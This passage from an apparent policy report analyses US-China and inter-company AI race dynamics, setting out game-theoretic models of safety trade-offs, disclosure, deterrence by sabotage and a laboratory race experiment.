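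Aschenbrenner and the Manhattan Trap differ mainly on how likely it is that winning the race would end in loss of control or war. People who think they can avoid both will demand near-certainty that China is complying with an agreement, which no inspection system is likely to provide, but those who think winning would probably end in disaster can accept a lot of doubt.

The argument also covers only part of the competition. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because the same systems have civilian and military uses and will spread through the whole economy. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence, because it does not exist yet and building it would require huge, visible facilities. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

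### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, treat the threat of attack as a source of stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would know this and so would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this already exists and that governments should make it safer, for example by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

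Critics doubt that states could tell when to sabotage a rival's AI project. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but no single event separates ordinary AI progress from a bid for dominance, and outsiders might be unable to see a software breakthrough. Sabotage might also fail, or delay a project by only a few months if the developer has copies of its models elsewhere. A state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide or fortify its facilities, which would make its rivals more suspicious.

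The comparison with nuclear weapons is also inexact because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to strike first, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, over a danger that has not yet arrived. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. That outcome supports the claim that states would threaten sabotage, but not that the threat would keep the peace. If waiting too long makes sabotage useless, frightened governments will want to act early, on ambiguous evidence. Openness and inspections would reduce that problem, but two governments able to agree on inspections could perhaps agree on restraint directly.

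### Whether dropping safety rules buys security

A government that fears falling behind may remove safety rules to develop AI faster, and its rivals may then feel they must do the same. Abiri calls this mutually assured deregulation. Abiri argues that deregulating makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, the rules slow developers substantially, and getting ahead adds more security than removing the safeguards takes away.

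The American lead over China in AI has been short but has not disappeared. Abiri cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which reports that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025 on a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Over roughly the same period, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and nearly twelve times the private investment. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points during 2024, though the best models were nearing the maximum score by then, which shrinks gaps by itself. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months.

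Abiri accepts that a one-year lead could justify the sacrifice if it were decisive, and Aschenbrenner expects a decisive advantage. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but much of the research behind this claim comes from environmental law and may not apply to AI. The case is strongest on safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. If capabilities spread within months, a country that weakens these safeguards will remain vulnerable after its advantage is gone.

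There is less evidence that the two countries deregulate in response to each other. China dropped its licensing plan in July 2023, before Biden issued the safety order that Trump later revoked, so China was not copying American deregulation. It could still have been reacting to American technology, as Zeng's account implies.

### Chinese reactions to the calls to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 essay was an unusual test of how China would respond to a leading American developer publicly proposing restraint. China's Foreign Ministry called the warning fearmongering, and the state-backed Global Times described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans calling for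 a slowdown and those opposing one both wanted to contain China.

Along with a slowdown, Amodei asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. From Beijing's side, the proposal was for the leader to slow down while making sure that nobody caught up. Beijing had not misread the essay, so its reaction is not a case of the security dilemma in which a safety measure is mistaken for an attack. *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, warns of that error, arguing that talk of a race encourages policymakers to see even precautions as offensive moves.

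Chinese commentators also had a commercial objection. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) observed that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models. The Chinese government had its own reason to object loudly because it was about to negotiate over chips. So the episode does not show how China would respond to an American slowdown without chip controls, and nobody with the power to deliver such a slowdown has offered one.

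### What the two governments have agreed

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but they held no such talks under Trump until September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

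An incident channel could stop a false alarm from starting a spiral by letting one country quickly explain an accident to the other. Xiao points out that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and that there might be little time to find out which it was. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and it burdens each side so little that even a government determined to win would accept it. Agreeing to it is therefore poor evidence that either country prefers restraint.

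Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A player in an assurance game would set the November condition, but so would a government that accepts only limits that protect its lead. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

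China's position is similarly ambiguous. China endorses international cooperation on AI, and in July 2026 it launched an organisation for that purpose with 29 member countries. But Abiri notes that in its position paper on AI governance, China opposes any framework that could constrain its progress.

### Which premises hold

There is good evidence that each side reacts to the other, especially on chips, where controls have been followed by workarounds and then tighter controls since 2022. Both sides are clearly motivated partly by fear of the other, but also by commercial interest and, in China, by fear for the regime. Each side also has trouble telling the other's precautions from attempts to gain an advantage, sometimes because a single policy is both.

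The premise that both governments would rather hold back together than win has much weaker support. Washington wants safety while keeping a lead, and Beijing wants safety along with access to chips. Neither has proposed a limit that would bind both equally, so each could be seeking security, as the spiral model assumes, or advantage, as the deterrence model assumes. It also has not been established that the two governments are racing towards the same thing.

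China's response to an American slowdown would depend on the terms, so a forecast should not assume that a slowdown would calm China or that China would use it to pull ahead. A slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls will probably strengthen China's drive to make its own chips, whatever it does for safety in the United States. A slowdown on equal terms has no precedent, and it is unknown whether China's response would reduce the safety benefit or add to it.

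## How knowledge of rivals and safer technology change a race

In some formal models, openness between rivals and safety research can each raise the risk of disaster, even though they are among the most common proposals for making AI less dangerous. A developer may take more chances after learning that a competitor is close behind, or that a powerful system has become less likely to fail.

### A race among teams that fear losing

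*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a *capability*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a *safety level* s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

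Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. A team gains little by skimping when μ is large, but when μ is close to 0, skimping decides the race and all the teams abandon safety.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. A team does not care who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

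Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s whoever builds it and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The team therefore gains εse/μ. It also pays a price, because in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the price:

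se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, s is exactly 1 and there is no risk of disaster.

If each team learns its own capability, x, but not its rival's, its safety level in this example becomes x/2. Weak teams take more risks because they expect to lose otherwise, while strong teams can be more careful and still have a good chance of winning. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 percent.

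If all capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, three-quarters of races have a lead of less than 1, so the leader usually chooses less than full safety, and the risk rises to 42 percent.

When μ is at least en − e + 1, the general formulas for the risk of disaster are:

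Own capability known: (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n]

All capabilities public: 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)μ^n]

The table also includes two cases with a smaller μ, for which the first formula has a different form.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Own capability known | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
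| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity nearly halves the risk wherever the risk is above zero. In the third row, public information is safer than private information, which can happen when both enmity and μ are low. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but with private information and a high μ they can reduce it slightly, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Gan describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms also shifts its resources towards speed.

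### Fear of losing and fear of AI

The teams in this model cut corners because they fear losing, not because they fear AI. They know exactly how likely a disaster is at each safety level, and that knowledge restrains them. The model therefore does not show that believing in a shared danger causes racing.

The model instead implies that believing a disaster would be worse lowers the risk. Suppose the teams come to believe that their loss from a disaster, compared with their own success, would be twice as large, while their loss from a rival's success stays the same. Only the ratio of the two losses affects their choices, so this has the same effect as halving enmity. In the two-team example, the risk falls from 33 to 19 percent with private information and from 42 to 23 percent with public information.

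In the model's terms, Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence will be militarily decisive would raise enmity, because it makes a rival's victory look worse. A warning that nobody will be able to control superintelligence would lower enmity. Many public warnings contain both claims.

### When the leader does not always win

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, however small the margin. A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, argues that this kind of rule drives a race to the bottom. If a rival is barely ahead, a tiny cut in safety turns certain defeat into certain victory and adds almost no risk. The rival can then make a tiny cut of its own. If luck also plays a part, a tiny cut improves the odds only slightly and may not be worth making.

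The post derives a condition for a race between two developers. A developer should move effort from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < relative loss if its rival wins

For example, shifting effort away from safety might lower the chance of a safe AI from 80 to 76 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent, and raise the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, a relative rise of 10 percent. The relative fall is half the relative rise, so the shift makes sense only if the rival's victory would be worth less than half as much to the developer as its own. If the rival is much more careful, its victory may be worth at least as much as the developer's own, and the developer should put more effort into safety.

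One reader of the post concluded that it is probably harmless for teams to know more about each other, because nobody can be sure who will win and the runners-up can still profit. Another reader replied that every small improvement in AI brings money and power at once, which creates pressure to cut corners even if the race has no single prize.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put the objection about luck to a formal test. They keep the 2013 set-up for two states but let the weaker performer win sometimes. If a state's score is d points higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

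1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the 2013 one.

Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little to gain by taking risks. States that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger when races are highly decisive and enmity is high. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and close rivals that know each other's strength quickly become more careful. States that don't know their rivals' strength adjust more slowly, because weak ones still take risks when they imagine their rivals are strong. With μ = 1.44 and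 an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

The objection to winner-takes-all scoring is therefore right about public and private information, but it does not show that information in general makes a race safer. Whatever the value of m, states that know no one's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as states that know only their own. That result has little practical use, since developers cannot avoid knowing how good their own models are.

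How decisive the AI race is remains uncertain and may change. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as the route to success becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and American spending and secrecy grew. Developers act on how decisive they believe the race is, so exaggerated claims that a breakthrough is near could make them less careful.

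Both models are also too optimistic because they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real competitors all test dangerous systems along the way. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, risk rises, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. In the two-team example with no information, if both teams' precautions count equally and the team with the highest score always wins, each team chooses a safety level of only 0.5. The risk of disaster then rises from 0 to 50 percent.

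### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues match their model to four historical cases. They use the missile gap as an example of a race with private information and a large real gap between the rivals. If the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few missiles it had, the United States might have built fewer. In the space race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the two sides were close. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but after Sputnik he sped it up, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later.

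South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, completing its first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not race to match it. In the last case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and even technically able ones such as Argentina and Brazil have chosen not to race.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. There is only one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private), and each has other explanations. For example, countries that join the treaty receive help with civilian nuclear power and risk retaliation if they build a bomb. In the missile gap case, Khrushchev was bluffing, whereas states in the model cannot lie about their capabilities or choose what to reveal. After hearing his boasts, the American government would have needed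 more than another Soviet statement to change its mind.

### Disclosure to rivals who can respond

Both models are also static, so each side chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the other does. A developer can therefore learn how close the race is, but not whether its rival has slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh favour disclosure because of that second use of information. In their model of two firms that can change speed at any time, a firm that secretly exceeds an agreed pace builds a lead before its rival can respond. The lead is L × (1 − g), where L is the delay before the rival finds out and g is the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed. For example, with a six-month delay and an agreed pace of half speed, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months at full speed. A longer delay makes cheating more attractive, so firms can benefit from committing to reveal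 their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

More transparency does not always help, however. In a related model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is irreversible and each firm detects its rival's stop only after a delay. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster, because neither can expect a timely response if it stops. Faster detection tempts each firm to wait for its rival to stop first. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, increasing transparency can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and restores it only once detection is fast enough.

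What a company discloses therefore matters as much as whether it discloses anything. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies describe the capabilities of models they use internally, so that outsiders can judge the risks and the pace of progress. But it warns that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors may speed up their own AI research. An evaluator could perhaps avoid this by telling rivals only whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace. Rivals would then know whether it was cheating, but not how close they were to overtaking it.

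### Safer technology and riskier deployment

Safety research can backfire by encouraging people to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues model two states that gain knowledge over time and decide when to deploy a dangerous technology. Each can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. If neither state is using the most powerful version, making it safer may tempt one of them to deploy it.

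A simplified example with one state shows how this happens. Suppose a disaster would do the state 100 units of harm. The modest version has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 2 percent chance of disaster. The powerful version has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of disaster, which safety research then lowers to 8 percent. Otherwise, the state loses the race. It deploys whichever version has the lower expected harm.

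| Cost of losing | Disaster risk of powerful version | Expected cost, modest | Expected cost, powerful | State deploys | Resulting disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (low enmity) | 15% | 19.4 | 22.5 | Modest version | 2% |
| 30 (low enmity) | 8% | 19.4 | 17.6 | Powerful version | 8% |
| 60 (high enmity) | 15% | 36.8 | 30.0 | Powerful version | 15% |
| 60 (high enmity) | 8% | 36.8 | 27.2 | Powerful version | 8% |

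At low enmity, the research raises the risk of disaster from 2 to 8 percent. The state was not using the powerful version before, so the research has no direct effect to offset the added risk. At high enmity, the state was already using the powerful version, so the same research lowers the risk from 15 to 8 percent. The research is more likely to backfire at low enmity because the state has more caution to give up. High enmity is still never an advantage, since the risk is at least as great as at low enmity both before and after the research.

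At low enmity, too, each further improvement to the powerful version reduces the risk once the state has switched to it. That version's disaster risk would have to fall below 2 percent, however, to leave the world safer than it was at the start. A small improvement can therefore increase the risk overall, even though a large enough one would reduce it.

Safety research can lead the state to a riskier choice only if the state would otherwise have deployed a modest, safer version of the technology instead of the powerful one. But research that makes the modest version safer or more useful gives the state a reason to stay with it. Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation can still reverse a safety improvement when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no amount of knowledge makes the technology completely safe, and when more than two states compete.

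None of this is a general argument against safety research. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online tool for exploring such trade-offs, calls AI safety research plausibly "extremely important for future flourishing", but concludes that technical research may not be enough without attention to how developers use the results. An AI company that already deploys its most powerful systems as soon as possible resembles the high-enmity case, in which safety improvements help, while one that is holding back a model because it is too dangerous is closer to the low-enmity case.

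### The capable laggard

Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a race is most dangerous if the competitors are level. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners on safety, so it waits. If it catches up, the shared risk rises.

When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, the risk can fall if the laggard catches up. While it is behind, it might win by deploying its best technology, which it does not yet understand well. If it waits, the leader will probably win. Once it has caught up, it can achieve the same performance more safely because it knows more, and it has a reasonable chance of winning without a gamble. The leader may also deploy early to finish the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a similar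 link between falling behind and unsafe development among laboratory participants.

This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which a narrow lead makes the winner careless. The models differ because in the one by Stafford and colleagues, a state becomes more capable by learning more about the technology, which also allows it to deploy a given version more safely. In the 2013 model, extra capability for the runner-up only increases the pressure on the leader.

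If the United States and China are racing towards the same thing, China is close enough behind to count as a capable laggard. Restrictions that keep China slightly behind could then be more dangerous than parity or a very large American lead, but only if China's leaders consider an American victory nearly as bad as a disaster. A laggard that caught up by stealing a rival's model would gain the capability without the understanding that makes parity safer.

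## When greater danger makes rivals slow down

In the race models described so far, developers cut corners because they fear losing, and the danger of a disaster holds them back. In one economic model from 2026, enough danger can stop the race. In another from the same year, companies that know the danger race anyway, because each wants the prize for coming first and ignores part of the harm it might do.

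### A race against a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level there is a risk of disaster, which can grow with the distance. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. *Pacing* means advancing at the same speed as safety.

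A firm's profit grows at a rate α times its own speed and shrinks at a rate β times its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, both profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at g(α − β). With a discount rate r, a stream of profits that starts at 1 is worth

Both pace: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Both race: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

where λ is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would lower the value of racing by as much as the actual hazard does. Two level firms do at least as well by pacing when

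λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the rivals give up by slowing down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the cutoff is 0.5. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing is worth 0.345.

Both firms would rather pace, but they may still race. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses growth without the benefit of a slower rival. In the same example, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down until a determined rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. A leader does better by slowing down alone only above a second cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the assurance game. Above the second cutoff, always racing is no longer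 an equilibrium strategy.

The table applies these formulas to a hazard that is constant above the safety level, with time in years. The last column shows how long firms could hide their progress from each other before pacing broke down.

| Hazard a year | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Equilibria | Longest delay in detection that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | Racing only | None |
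| 0.6 | 45% | Racing or pacing | About 1 month |
| 0.9 | 59% | Racing or pacing | About 7 months |
| 1.1 | 67% | Pacing only | Any |

The firms facing a hazard of 0.4 end up in more danger than those facing 1.1, because only the second pair is sure to slow down. A warning that raised both firms' estimates from 0.4 to 1.1 could remove the danger. A warning that raised them to 0.6 would make it possible for both firms to slow down, but each would still need a reason to expect the other to do so.

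Firms in the model will keep racing despite a one-in-three chance of disaster each year because they count only their own lost profits and because racing makes those profits grow very fast. If racing together raised profits at a rate of 20 percent a year instead of 100, a hazard of 0.1 would be enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

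Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 could pace. In the deployment example of the previous section, safety research instead gave a state reason to use a riskier system. The results differ because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use safety progress to grow without taking any risk.

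A warning may also come too late to slow the firms down, even if both believe it. When they are already far above the safety level, a pause leaves them exposed to the hazard and forgoing growth while safety catches up. If the gap is large enough, they prefer to keep racing.

### Hidden capabilities

Hidden progress makes it more tempting to cheat on an agreed pace, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that this matters most at intermediate hazards, where the threat of a renewed race keeps both firms to the agreed pace. Openness can't produce pacing when the hazard is below the first cutoff, while pacing remains possible above the second however long progress stays hidden.

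Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding test of equilibrium in this version of the model, and racing passes it at every level of hazard because danger depends only on the more advanced firm. If two firms are equally advanced and one is certain to race, the other cannot make anyone safer by slowing down. Great danger therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

### Rivals who disagree about the danger

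Both firms in the main model know the hazard and agree on it, but real developers do not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, and a scenario in which a full-speed race carries a 75 percent risk.

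Fudenberg and Koh do not model such disagreement, but their condition for lasting restraint suggests its effect. Each firm must prefer pacing given its own estimate of the hazard, so restraint depends on the less worried firm. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races, even though the firms' average estimate, 0.65, is above the cutoff. The more firms there are, the more likely it is that at least one has an estimate low enough to race.

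If the worried firm is level with its rival, it gains nothing by slowing down alone, but if it is ahead and worried enough, it may slow down anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and includes a similar case, in which a leader that fears catastrophe pauses while the laggard races to close the gap. The pause lowers the danger only until the laggard catches up.

A warning about AI is therefore most useful if it persuades the developer least inclined to believe it. If it persuades only developers who are already cautious, it could widen the disagreement and leave the sceptics leading the race.

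### When the danger cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh. Tan studies a race already under way, in which the first to deploy the technology takes nearly everything, and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy.

Suppose a working AI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, and that it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, with a loss of 100 for each side. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −20, because the disaster is just as likely and the side that waits gains nothing, so deploying first is better by 8. If the loss is 1,000 instead, the two values become −192 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 8. Both sides would be better off if neither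 deployed, which is worth 0 to each.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rivals deploy at an expected loss. This region grows as the disaster gets worse. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters would not slow such a race, because they leave the winner's prize intact. Making the deployer alone liable or sharing the prize would break the symmetry. But the threat of liability for the largest disasters is hard to believe, because the courts might not survive to enforce it.

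The argument depends on the rival deploying regardless. If the rival would wait as long as the first side waited, the first side would be choosing between 0 and −12, and a worse disaster would make waiting more attractive. Tan accepts that timing matters and contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the race has not begun and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also resume or abandon restraint at any time, so one firm's slowdown can change what the other does.

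Whether greater danger slows a race thus depends largely on whether each side thinks its rivals would match its restraint. Further evidence of shared danger won't slow a developer that is convinced its rivals will never stop, but evidence that they would slow down too is more likely to.

### The prize and the ignored hazard

Gan builds a numerical model of a commercial race between three companies. The race covers the takeoff, the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. It uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

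Two forces make the companies race. The first is competition for a commercial prize, in which arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. The second is the *hazard externality*, which means that a company ignores the damage a catastrophe it caused would do to the other two.

Gan measures both by asking how much cumulative hazard another month of delay must remove before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all three so as to maximise their joint gains, the answer is just the monthly discount rate, r = 0.0025. For a company in a race of N companies, it is

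Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ is how strongly the contest rewards each month of head start and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three would demand together. Of the difference, the hazard externality accounts for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075.

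| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

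Removing either force alone prevents most of the danger, because each makes the other worse. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives more weight to every advantage of speed, including its chance at the prize. A single figure for how much of the danger comes from competition is therefore misleading, because the amount depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent.

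The 75 percent risk at full speed is an assumption, as are most of the table's inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as scenario judgments, not estimates. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model therefore cannot test how strongly companies compete, though it can compare policies under the same assumptions. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains less of the gap.

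In principle, openness could replace the common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger its research added to the shared technology. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the common-rule pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use whatever the companies published.

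### What one company's restraint achieves

Suppose one of the three companies alone cuts its capability research to the common-rule level. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan calculates that this drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Measured as cumulative hazard instead, the risk falls from 1.39 to about 0.84, a reduction roughly 40 percent as large as the common rule's. Most of it comes from the restrained company's own slowdown. That company produced a third of the hazard, so slowing down removes a third of what a rule for all three would, or about 0.44. The rivals' partial slowdown removes about another 0.1, which gives an offset ratio of roughly −0.25. In this example, restraint achieves less than a common rule because it covers only one company.

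Rivals could also respond in the opposite way, because a company that slows down changes their odds of winning as well as the danger they face. Gan shows that with three companies, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and to speed up if it is less. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown initially produces no response. Only a large one clearly makes the rivals slow down. Nobody knows the real ratio well enough to say whether it is above or below three.

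In the model, a voluntary pledge by all three companies to keep to the common-rule pace would not last either. Each company would gain by speeding up again, because at that pace another month of delay reduces the hazard by far less than a racing company would require to accept the delay.

### An accord that does not limit speed

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and have an internal team make sure that those controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee are to provide further checks. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop AI.

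Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as it did before. Turning the same commitments into law would not change that. The accord could still lower the risk if the audits led companies to do more safety research. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the companies speed up their capability research in response. With a common rule on speed as well, the probability falls to 4.1 percent.

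So a rule that doesn't limit speed might do slightly more good than one company nearly halting, but only if it made all three companies do five times as much safety research, which the accord doesn't require. Gan's model may also undervalue the audits, because it leaves out their main purpose of catching dangerous behaviour before it does harm.

Companies also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66 percent. Measured in hazard, the offset ratio is about 0.2. Companies speed up because the restraint that slows them when danger rises weakens when it falls.

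### What people do in a race game

Experiments can test whether people respond to danger as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants played rival technology companies. In each round they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won a prize far larger than the payments from the rounds, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

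The main analysis covered 338 people.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

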